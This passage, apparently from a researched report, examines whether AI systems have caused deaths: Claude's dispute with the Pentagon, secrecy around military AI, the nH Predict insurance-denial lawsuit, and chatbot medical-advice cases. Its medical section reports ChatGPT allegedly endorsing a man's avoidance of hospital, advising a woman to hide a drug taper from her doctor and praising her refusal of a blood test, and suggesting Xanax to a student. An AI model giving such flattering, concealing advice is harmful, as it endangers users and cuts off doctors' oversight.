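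The ban on autonomous warfare was partly about reliability, while the ban on surveillance is mainly about civil liberties. When Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, he said the best current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

This is useful evidence, because a company has little commercial reason to play down its product to a large customer. But it applies only to weapons with no human in the loop. Anthropic did not object in the same way to an analyst reading Claude's summary of an intelligence file, which is closer to what the press has described in Venezuela and Iran. The company presumably thought Claude was good enough for that work, but its willingness to sell a model for a task is weak evidence that the model does it well.

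The Pentagon argued that it should be free to use a model for anything the law allows. Hegseth had said in January that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". After the raid, a senior official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military had used its software, and that the question suggested the company might disapprove. The official worried that a supplier could put an operation and the people carrying it out at risk.

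Anthropic denied making any such call to the department. Scientific American reported that an Anthropic executive had put the question to Palantir, and both accounts may be true. Anthropic disputes that the question was meant as disapproval.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September by two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. That finding does not establish how often Claude makes mistakes, or whether any of them has caused a death.

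Researchers have also tested LLMs in war games, where some models escalated simulated crises as far as nuclear strikes. Those results may be a reason for caution, but the escalation was simulated and is not a documented harm.

### What secrecy hides

The military usually holds the records that could connect a model's output to a death. In Israel, describing military technology without government approval is a crime, so most witnesses are anonymous and can describe only their own part of the work.

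Some of the records may not exist. According to The Washington Post, intelligence reports for senior Israeli commanders did not show whether a finding came from a human analyst or an algorithm. One former official was not sure that the people who wrote the reports knew the difference. Even an inquiry with full access might be unable to determine which targets depended on a machine translation.

Secrecy makes claims of benefit just as hard to check. The Israeli military says its AI tools have often reduced civilian casualties, but it has not published supporting data. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence for similar claims about Project Maven.

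The known errors are also an unrepresentative sample. The "payment" and "finals" mistakes became public because an officer noticed them in time and later spoke to a reporter. Nobody can report a mistranslation that goes unnoticed, and the person it puts on a target list looks like any other target in the files.

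## Have algorithms that deny insurance claims caused deaths, and are they language models?

The two programs that American critics most often blame for harmful insurance denials, nH Predict and PxDx, are not language models. Several patients died after an insurer that used nH Predict stopped paying for their care, and one man's estate says the denials led to his death. Nobody has shown that the algorithm caused those denials, or that a patient would have lived longer if the insurer had kept paying.

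### How an insurer decides what to pay for

American insurers review care at three points. In prior authorisation, the insurer decides before a treatment whether to pay for it. In a continued-stay review, it decides whether to keep paying for a patient who is already in a facility. It can also refuse a claim after the treatment, which leaves someone else with the bill. The first two are more likely to lead to a death, because they can change the care a patient gets.

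Most of the disputed denials come from Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, and Medicare Advantage lets them get their benefits through a private insurer. About half of those eligible do so.

The care in dispute is mostly post-acute care, which patients need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, describes the main settings. A skilled nursing facility provides daily nursing or therapy, an inpatient rehabilitation facility provides more intensive therapy under a specialist doctor, and a long-term acute care hospital takes patients with complex needs who must see a doctor every day. Some patients get nursing or therapy at home.

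Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled care every day and, as a practical matter, cannot get it anywhere else. People can disagree in good faith about whether a patient qualifies. For example, an 85-year-old who cannot climb her stairs may be unsafe at home but not need a nurse or therapist every day.

UnitedHealth Group owns both the insurer UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth, the company that manages post-acute care for it. By UnitedHealth's account, a decision on a nursing stay works like this:

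1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, reviews the patient's records. Coordinators can approve care but cannot deny it.
2. If the coordinator is unsure that Medicare's criteria are met, a medical director, who is a physician, reviews the case and decides.
3. If the medical director refuses, the patient receives a notice with the date on which coverage will end. This can be two days away.
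4. The patient can appeal to an independent reviewer called a Quality Improvement Organization, and then ask it to reconsider. After that come an administrative law judge and the Medicare Appeals Council.

naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors.

### What nH Predict estimates

nH Predict compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier ones. According to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023), it uses the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. The result is a report with an estimated length of stay, the progress the patient is likely to make, the help she will need at home and the chance that she will have to go back to hospital. nH Predict is therefore a predictive algorithm, and it existed years before insurers could have bought anything like ChatGPT.

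The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a proposed class action in Minnesota, alleges that UnitedHealth turned the estimate into a limit on coverage. It says managers told staff to keep nursing stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or fired those who did not. The 1% figure comes from reporting by the medical news site STAT. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, so the target presumably applied to averages over many patients, but a coordinator who let several patients stay an extra week would still have had trouble meeting it.

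UnitedHealth, by contrast, says that coordinators use nH Predict to plan for discharge, for example by ordering safety equipment for the home. It says that only physicians deny coverage, and that they do not rely on the algorithm to do so. It also says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorisation in May 2023, and that naviHealth does not use it for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals.

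But UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, so the prediction could affect when coverage ends even if every physician ignores it. Suppose an estimate of 16 days leads the coordinator to schedule a review for day 14, and a physician then decides that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care. Without the estimate, the review might have come on day 21, and the patient would have had another week of coverage.

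Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a simpler program that compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis codes for which Cigna will pay. It counts as a predictive algorithm in the broad sense used here because it sorts claims into categories, though it works more like a lookup table than a forecast. It does not write or interpret sentences. Wendell Potter, a prominent critic of the insurance industry, relays an allegation from a separate lawsuit in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna has said that PxDx reviews claims only after patients have had their treatment. If so, a denial could not stop the treatment in question, though it could still cause debt and put people off later care.

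### The patients in the Lokken case

The lawsuit began in November 2023. Seven of the nine patients whose families or estates have been plaintiffs are now dead, judging by the court papers. The table lists the plaintiffs' allegations about them.

| Patient | After coverage ended | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Gene Lokken | His family paid for him to stay in the nursing facility | In the facility, a year later (July 2023) |
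| Dale Tetzloff | He paid for assisted living | While living there (October 2023) |
| Jackie Martin | He went home | Four days after his return (May 2023) |
| Carolyn Williams | She went home, fell and later returned to a facility. When coverage ended again, the family paid | In the facility, within a week (May 2023) |
| Frank Perry | He went home several times and had repeated falls | By February 2026 |
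| Carol Clemens | She went home, fell and had a brain bleed | By September 2026 |
| William Hull | He went home without the nursing care his doctors recommended, and had a stroke | By September 2026 |

For most of the seven deaths in this table, the plaintiffs do not allege that AI was the cause, so the table is not a count of deaths caused by AI.

Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. His doctor recommended hospice care, but he improved and began physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid for 19 days of it and then told him that more days in the facility were "not medically necessary". His family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month themselves until he died. On these facts, it is hard to see how the denial could have caused his death, since he kept his place in the nursing facility.

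Martin's case comes closest to an allegation that a denial caused a death. He broke his back in a fall in April 2023 and went from hospital to a nursing facility in Tennessee. On 2 May UnitedHealth sent a notice ending his coverage, and the independent reviewer overturned it. A second notice came on 10 May, and the reviewer overturned that too. When another came on 16 May, he gave up because he expected winning would only bring another denial. He went home on 19 May and died on 23 May.

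His estate says that the denials took away his chance to recover, "leading to his death", but the plaintiffs do not give a cause of death. The early discharge may have been decisive if he died of a blood clot that a nurse would have noticed, but he would probably have died in the facility as well if the cause was a sudden heart attack that nobody could have treated in time. His two successful appeals are good evidence that the earlier denials were wrong, but they are not evidence of what killed him.

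Hull's case shows most clearly how a denial could have contributed to a death. He had a heart attack in June 2023, and his doctors wanted him to move to a nursing facility. UnitedHealth refused prior authorisation on 24 July, so he went home, and four days later a stroke paralysed his left side. He had been showing symptoms that he did not recognise, and the plaintiffs argue that trained staff probably would have. This is plausible, because stroke treatment works better the sooner it starts. But he was still alive when the plaintiffs described the stroke in 2024, so linking it to his later death would require medical evidence.

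nH Predict also may not have been used for Hull's denial or for some of Perry's. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the algorithm for prior authorisation about two months before Hull was denied. If that is true, a person using other criteria turned him down. Some of Perry's denials were for inpatient rehabilitation, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict.

None of the seven deaths can be counted as caused by an LLM, because the software at issue, nH Predict, is not one. We also don't know whether nH Predict's output changed the decision in any of these cases or, for most of the patients, whether continued coverage would have delayed the death.

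### What the court will decide

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims, including insurance bad faith and negligence, because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. He let the other two, both contract claims, go forward. UnitedHealth's policies told customers that its clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, and the court can determine whether the company kept that promise without deciding who deserved more care.

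Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from completing the whole appeals process before suing. In the same opinion he wrote that the denials "resulted in worsening injuries and death in some cases". He was taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as in the early Garcia ruling, and was not finding that denials had killed people.

The trial is unlikely to settle the question either. According to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs want compensation for premiums they overpaid, or alternatively for the breach of contract. They have no claim for wrongful death, so a jury could find that UnitedHealth let an algorithm make decisions it had promised to leave to doctors and award damages without hearing how Jackie Martin died.

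The case may still produce the best evidence so far on whether nH Predict changed decisions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the court told UnitedHealth to hand over several kinds of documents:

- policies and training on nursing-facility claims from January 2017 onwards, which would show what changed when nH Predict arrived in 2019
- documents on how the company designed and used nH Predict, and whether it meant the algorithm to replace doctors' judgement
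- performance reviews, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who make recommendations on post-acute care
- forecasts of how much money naviHealth would save on post-acute care
- records of government investigations into its use of AI on such claims, and of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict.

UnitedHealth can withhold nH Predict's source code, its underlying data, and the rules and medical guidelines it is based on. Without these, outside experts can't easily test whether its estimates are accurate. They may not need to, because comparing the predicted discharge date with the denial date for thousands of patients would be more useful. If coverage kept ending on the predicted day for patients whose recoveries were very different, it would be hard to believe that doctors were deciding each case independently.

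In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all of the allegations and argues that a court cannot award damages that would in effect change premiums filed with a regulator. The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent other customers. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), their motion on that question is due on 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

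Texas attorney general Ken Paxton has opened his own investigation into whether UnitedHealth broke the state's consumer protection law, as *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported in October. The "alarming reports" of denied care that Paxton cited are grounds for the investigation, not findings from it.

### Is nH Predict wrong 90% of the time?

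Many posts and articles say nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but cannot yet prove. UnitedHealth denies the allegation.

Even if the reversal rate is correct, it is not an error rate. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal 100 of them and win 90. The reversal rate is 90%, but we know nothing about the 900 denials that nobody appealed. If we assume that the appeals all came out right, the true share of wrong denials could be almost anything:

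| Wrong denials among the 900 not appealed | Wrong denials in total | Share of all 1,000 denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 9% |
| 90 | 180 | 18% |
| 450 | 540 | 54% |
| 810 | 900 | 90% |

The 90% figure is right only if the denials that people appeal are typical of the rest, and they may not be. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so the reversal rate would overstate how many denials are wrong. But the sickest patients may be too ill or too discouraged to appeal. Martin won two appeals but did not appeal the next denial, so a count of appeals would miss the denial that sent him home.

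A denial may be reversed even if it wasn't a mistake, because the doctor sent in better records or the patient got worse in the meantime. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth gives in when a patient reaches an administrative law judge, to keep the case from going further. If so, some reversals reflect legal tactics rather than a second medical opinion.

Among the plaintiffs, Martin won both of his appeals, Clemens lost all three of hers, and Perry won two and lost four.

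A wrong denial is also different from a wrong prediction. If the same insurer correctly approved another 9,000 stays, and 900 of its 1,000 denials were wrong, then 90% of its denials would be errors but only 9% of its decisions would be. nH Predict estimates a number of days, so the natural measure of its accuracy is how many days it is off by, and nobody outside the company has published that figure.

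The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That number comes from 2021 data on plans sold through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, whose customers are mostly under 65. Potter gives figures for Medicare Advantage itself, where insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so insurers or reviewers overturned about 10% of all denials. The other 90% include some that insurers or reviewers upheld on appeal and about 2.8 million that nobody appealed.

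These figures cover every Medicare Advantage insurer and all kinds of care, so they do not measure nH Predict specifically, but they suggest that wrongful denials are common. If one in ten of the unchallenged denials was wrong, insurers wrongly refused 280,000 requests a year without correcting them.

### Did the algorithm increase denials?

The strongest evidence that something changed at UnitedHealth comes from an October 2024 report on Medicare Advantage by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, a finding the US District Court for the District of Minnesota noted in its March order.

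Investigators with access to company documents reported this finding, so it deserves more weight than the 90% figure. But UnitedHealth gained nH Predict at the same time as it handed its post-acute reviews to naviHealth, a different organisation with its own staff and training. The pandemic then changed which patients went to nursing facilities. We therefore can't determine from the doubling of denials how many were due to nH Predict.

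The distinction may not matter much to the patients. If a company decides to refuse more care and then buys software to help, denials might have risen even without the software. Blaming the algorithm in particular would require showing that naviHealth's reviewers would have approved more stays without seeing its estimates.

### Do denials kill people?

No study has measured how many people die because a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses post-acute care, but there is good evidence that losing coverage or facing higher costs can cause deaths.

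One of the best studies, *Health Insurance and Mortality* (2021) by Jacob Goldin, Ithai Lurie and Janet McCubbin, examined letters sent by the US tax authority. The agency wrote to most households that had paid a tax penalty for not having health insurance, explaining how to get coverage, and chose at random which households would not get a letter. People who got letters were more likely to sign up for insurance, and the middle-aged among them were less likely to die over the next two years. Because the letters were assigned at random, differences in health or income between the groups are unlikely to explain the results.

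Amitabh Chandra, Evan Flack and Ziad Obermeyer studied people who already had insurance in *The Health Costs of Cost-Sharing* (2024). Medicare's drug benefit used to have a gap in which patients suddenly paid much more for their medicines. People who joined at 65 had the same allowance before the gap whether they joined early or late in the year, so their month of birth affected how soon they were likely to reach it. Those with less to spend per month took fewer drugs, including valuable heart medicines, and more of them died.

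The second study is closer to the Lokken case, because its subjects were in Medicare and lost affordable access to a particular treatment. It also undermines a common defence of cost-cutting, that people who have to pay more will give up only the care they don't need. Even so, there are several reasons why neither result tells us how deadly a nursing-home denial is:

- The letters helped people who had no insurance at all. Someone whose nursing stay ends early can still see a doctor, go to hospital and fill prescriptions.
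- Stopping a heart drug abruptly is dangerous in itself. Going home a week early may or may not be, depending on who is there to help.
- The patients in the two studies were younger than most people in nursing facilities. Older patients are more fragile, but more of them would also have died soon in any case.
- Some families pay for the care themselves, as Lokken's did, so the denial doesn't always change the treatment.
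- Some denials are correct. A patient who leaves when she no longer needs skilled care loses little, and may avoid an infection she could have caught in the facility.

Insurance denials probably cause some deaths, because insurers refuse millions of requests a year, many of the patients are frail, and a fall or a missed stroke can be fatal. Showing that a particular denial caused a particular death requires much stronger evidence, and showing that an algorithm caused it requires stronger evidence still.

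Researchers could get a better answer if insurers shared their data. naviHealth has more than a hundred medical directors, and some presumably deny claims more often than others. If cases go to whoever is free, patients get a strict or lenient reviewer by chance. Comparing death rates between the two groups of patients would then show whether the extra denials caused deaths. A similar comparison of patients with earlier and later review dates could test the effect of nH Predict.

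### Where language models come in

Insurers now use LLMs, mostly for the paperwork around a decision. A patient's file can run to hundreds of pages of scanned notes, and an LLM can pull out the relevant facts, summarise them for a reviewer, compare them with the insurer's criteria and draft a letter. Hospitals use LLMs to write authorisation requests and appeals. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues have described this as an arms race between insurers and providers. They see benefits in faster approvals, but worry that AI will also speed up a review process that already makes many mistakes.

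It is hard to say how common LLMs are in these decisions. The association of American state insurance regulators surveyed health insurers and reported in 2025 that a large majority used AI. But "AI" in such surveys includes predictive algorithms and programs that sort claims, so the results don't show how many insurers use language models.

The same problem affects WISeR, a pilot that Medicare started in six states in January 2026. Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. Potter puts the number of reviews in 2023 at fewer than 400,000, against nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. Under WISeR, private companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some nerve stimulators and knee operations for arthritis. The companies earn a share of the money they save, which gives them a reason to refuse, but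 only a clinician can deny a request. Most of these services are not urgent, so a refusal probably carries a low risk of a quick death. Medicare's descriptions refer broadly to AI and machine learning, and don't establish which companies rely on an LLM.

Nobody has publicly tied a death to an LLM in claims review, but one could easily happen without anyone noticing the LLM's role. Suppose an LLM summarises a patient's nursing notes and leaves out that she needs two people to help her stand. A medical director reads the summary and ends her coverage, and she dies after a fall at home. This is the same kind of error as the missing allergy described earlier. The insurer would tell her family by letter that further care was unnecessary, and they would have no way of knowing an LLM had been involved. To find the error, someone would have to obtain the summary and compare it with the notes.

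The OECD's entry on insurance deaths doesn't belong in a count of LLM deaths, because the best-documented cases behind such reports involve predictive algorithms rather than language models.

### What the rules require

Federal rules now prohibit much of what the Lokken plaintiffs allege. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to decide medical necessity based on the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other qualified professional must review a case before the plan denies it as medically unnecessary. In February 2024, Medicare officials issued guidance saying that insurers could use an algorithm to predict a length of stay but could not end coverage based on that prediction alone. The guidance applies to LLMs as well as to older software. Most of the denials in the Lokken case came before these rules took effect.

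Since January 2025, a similar law in California has barred AI from denying care on grounds of medical necessity and required a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to decide. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own restrictions in 2025. These laws probably do little for people in Medicare Advantage, because under the Medicare Act federal standards replace state law for these plans, except on licensing and solvency. Tunheim dismissed most of the Lokken claims for the same reason.

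Insurers can also easily comply with a rule that a human must decide without anyone properly reviewing the claim. According to the lawsuit against Cigna, doctors signed the PxDx denials, but a reviewer who just approves a machine's output may not be much of a safeguard. It would help if insurers had to record what each reviewer opened, how long they spent on it, and how often they disagreed with the software. Regulators could then see whether reviewers were really making the decisions, and a family like the Martins could find out what the doctor had read before the coverage ended.

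## Has medical advice from chatbots killed or injured people?

Chatbot advice has very probably injured people. In the best-documented injury, doctors confirmed the poisoning but never saw the conversation. The families of two people who died have a plausible case that chatbot advice contributed, but neither case has reached trial. The lawyers have the conversations, but no independent expert has publicly examined whether the advice caused the harm.

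### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues at the University of Washington, describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department and told staff that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but afraid of the water they offered. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily.

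The main clue was a blood test that showed far too much chloride alongside normal sodium. The hospital's equipment can register bromide as chloride, so the doctors ordered a direct measurement, which showed 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. Bromide poisoning was common a century ago, when many sedatives contained bromide, but is now rare. The man recovered during a three-week hospital stay.

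As he improved, he explained what he had done. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and noticed that all the advice was about cutting out sodium. He decided to cut out chloride instead. He consulted ChatGPT, where he read that bromide can replace chloride, then bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of table salt for three months.

The doctors could not verify the conversation because they had no access to the chat log. They inferred from the dates that the patient had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and suspected that the answer was about some other use of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer also included bromide. It contained a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

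The doctors' test makes the man's account more believable, but it can't show what he read. A chatbot's answer depends on the wording of the question and on earlier messages, so he may have received a warning and ignored it. The Jerusalem Post reported as fact that ChatGPT had suggested the swap without specific health warnings, but the doctors had seen this only in their own test.

The man survived, so the case does not belong in any count of deaths. The poisoning is established, but the evidence that an LLM was involved is the word of a patient who was recovering from psychosis, though he had no obvious reason to invent it. ChatGPT's answer was probably a contributing cause, although the plan to give up chloride was the man's own and he could have got the idea of using bromide from a website about pool chemicals. Sodium bromide is not a food, and the doctors thought it highly unlikely that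 a medical expert would have mentioned it to someone looking for a salt substitute.

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by saying its terms of service make clear that ChatGPT is not intended for treating any health condition. OpenAI has since replaced both versions the man might have used. Two days after the case report came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new GPT-5 the company's most reliable model for health, according to HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today*.

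### The pastor with blood clots

Scott Winters, a pastor in his fifties, nearly died on 13 July 2025 of a pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. He sued OpenAI a year later. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes many of his conversations with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The quotations are useful evidence, but his lawyers chose them.

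Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors had dismissed his symptoms. On 8 June 2025 he became so dizzy while preaching that he had to stop. Paramedics examined him and judged him stable. He went home and spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner.

During those weeks ChatGPT attributed his dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It drew up a recovery plan and approved of his staying in the recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice a "physiologically sound path to recovery". Hours before the embolism he mentioned tenderness in his groin, which can be a sign of a clot in a leg vein, and ChatGPT replied that it was very likely "not something dangerous".

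In hospital, one doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia. By Winters's account, his doctors concluded that the embolism had developed because he moved so little. They also said that smaller embolisms might have caused his symptoms at home.

These two medical opinions lead to different accounts of what ChatGPT did wrong. If weeks in the recliner produced the clots, the advice to keep still was itself harmful. But if small clots were already causing the dizziness in early June, sitting in the recliner did not cause the first ones, and the main harm was the delay in getting treatment, since doctors could have given him blood thinners. Both could be partly right, because sitting still may have worsened small clots he already had.

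The case looks fairly strong on the third test, because Winters repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain that he did not need a doctor, and a different answer might well have sent him to one. The fourth test is harder to meet. Even without ChatGPT, he might have stayed in the recliner, because he was too dizzy to walk far and distrusted doctors, and the paramedics' verdict would have reassured him. His wife, a registered nurse, could not get him to hospital, though he says that ChatGPT encouraged him to keep his distance from his family.

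OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Early on, ChatGPT told Winters to consult a healthcare provider, but his lawyers say these reminders became rarer as he used it more and eventually stopped.

The complaint's section on jurisdiction refers to a "fatal injury", although Winters is alive. The phrase was probably left over from another suit, but it could mislead anyone compiling deaths from court papers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1609* (2026) correctly describes the case as a hospitalisation and marks the claims about ChatGPT as allegations.

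### The woman who stopped her epilepsy medicine

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman in Seattle, died on or about 12 February 2026. She had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for several years. Amazon had told her it was eliminating her job, and she worried the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in job interviews. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose.

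Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October. They allege that GPT-4o produced a plan to take her from her full dose to nothing in about 25 days, starting on 16 January, and later sped it up. They say that she had seizures as the dose fell and that ChatGPT described her symptoms as part of her recovery.

She saw her doctor on 29 January. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the parents allege that ChatGPT had advised her not to mention the taper. She declined a blood test that would have revealed it, and ChatGPT praised the decision. If the logs show this, it is the most damaging allegation in the case, because the doctor was the person best placed to stop her.

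*The New York Times* examined the logs and found that she raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to doctors and trust them, but usually did not. Because these findings come from journalists, they deserve more weight than the parents' description of the chats.

The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Doctors use this term when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and a post-mortem finds no other explanation, so it does not identify what triggered the death. Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, below the laboratory's range of 3 to 14. Drug levels can change after death, and nobody found her for about two days, but a level this low is good evidence that she had cut her dose.

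The original 25-day schedule was slower than the American label for lamotrigine requires, since the label recommends reducing the dose in steps over at least two weeks. But the label is written for doctors who have decided that a patient should stop and who can watch for trouble or prescribe a replacement. The worse failures may have been helping her stop without a doctor and continuing to help after the seizures began.

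SUDEP also happens to people who take their medicine. It kills roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, or about one in 13,000 in any four weeks. A particular person would be very unlikely to die of it by chance just as she finished a taper, but we only know about Wan because she died. If 13,000 people with epilepsy asked a chatbot about their medicine in the same four weeks, we would expect about one of them to die of SUDEP even if all the advice was harmless.

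The return of her seizures makes coincidence less likely, because uncontrolled convulsive seizures are the main known risk factor for SUDEP. If the taper more than doubled her risk, she would more likely than not have lived through those weeks without it. An increase that large seems plausible, but it will take expert evidence to establish. Even then, it would be unclear whether she would have tapered without ChatGPT. She wanted to reduce the drug before ChatGPT wrote any schedule, and she could have found one elsewhere. But ChatGPT also answered her worries 158 times, which a leaflet could not have done.

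OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT, no longer available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after she is thought to have died. KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026) calls the taper rapid. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* highlights the claim that ChatGPT was practising medicine without a licence.

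### The student who asked about drugs

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student in California, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026. For months he had asked ChatGPT about recreational drugs, and PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* describes screenshots in which it laid out the pros and cons of combining substances. (The headline treats the central allegation as a fact.)

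On the day he died, Nelson wrote that kratom, a herbal drug, had made him nauseous. His parents allege that ChatGPT then suggested Xanax, a sedative, though he had not asked about it. According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, they also allege that ChatGPT acknowledged he was high but did not warn him that the combination could kill him. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* gives the same basic account.

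A later toxicology report found alcohol as well as Xanax and kratom, according to Particle.news' *Family Sues OpenAI Over Teen’s Overdose, Seeks to Halt ChatGPT Health*. Alcohol makes sedatives more dangerous. If Nelson had told ChatGPT that he was drinking, the missing warning would be a much worse error. If he hadn't, the software had incomplete information about the lethal mixture, though a careful pharmacist would have asked what else he had taken.

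It is also unclear whether he would have taken Xanax that day without the suggestion. He was already experimenting with drugs, and people who do so often combine them. The chat log should help, because the suggestion is much stronger evidence if it came before he mentioned Xanax than if he had already decided to take it.

OpenAI told Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*) that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that it is not a substitute for medical care. OpenAI made the same point about the older version in Wan's case. This may well be true, and it matters when estimating the risk today, but it is irrelevant to why either of them died.

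| | Death established? | LLM involved? | Did its output change what someone did? | Otherwise no death? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide patient | No, he recovered | Probably, by his own account | Probably | Does not apply. The poisoning would probably not have happened |
| Winters | No, he survived | Yes, his lawyers quote the chats | Probably | Does not apply. Earlier treatment might have prevented the embolism |
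| Wan | Yes | Yes, journalists examined the logs | Probably | Plausible but unproven |
| Nelson | Yes | Yes, his parents' lawyers have screenshots | Alleged | Uncertain, partly because of the alcohol |

There are probably other deaths that nobody has connected with a chatbot. All four of these people either talked to a doctor or left chats that a relative could read, and someone followed up. A man who asks a chatbot about chest pain, reads that it is probably heartburn and dies that night may leave only a locked phone and a death certificate that records a heart attack.

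### How well do chatbots and their users do in tests?

Researchers also test chatbots on invented patients, because individual cases can't be used to work out how often chatbots give dangerous advice. In a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public read short medical scenarios and had to decide what might be wrong and where to seek help. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three LLMs, including GPT-4o, or whatever source they would normally use at home. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

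The models usually named a relevant condition when tested on their own. People who used the same models did far worse, and no better than those who used their normal sources. Some left out important details when they typed their questions. Others received a correct suggestion mixed in with wrong ones and did not pick it out.

So a model's score on a medical exam is a poor guide to what happens when a worried person uses it. But this explanation fits some documented cases better than others. Winters gave ChatGPT a lot of information, including test results and blood pressure readings, and says he followed its advice closely, so if his account is right, the problem was the advice itself.

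Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. They ran the test without human users, on 60 cases written by clinicians and covering 21 areas of medicine. They presented each case in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses. According to Tech Justice Law's summary of the results, ChatGPT Health missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies.

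That result is worrying because the model was given the whole case. But this is a summary by lawyers who are suing the company. Interpreting the miss rate also requires the rate of false alarms, since a program that sent everybody to hospital would never miss an emergency. It also requires knowing how often doctors or telephone advice lines miss emergencies when given the same written cases.

The 960 responses also came from only 60 cases, each presented in 16 versions, so they are weaker evidence than responses to 960 separate cases would be. If 15 of the 60 cases were emergencies, the miss rate would depend on those 15, and two or three unusually tricky ones could change it a lot. OpenAI has released newer models since the test, so the miss rate may be different for ChatGPT Health today.

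The Winters complaint adds that a newer model scored below 70% on "realistic" conversations in August 2025. This probably refers to HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which answers earn points for meeting criteria written by doctors. An answer can lose points for being vague or leaving out something minor, so a score of 70% does not mean 30% of the answers were dangerous.

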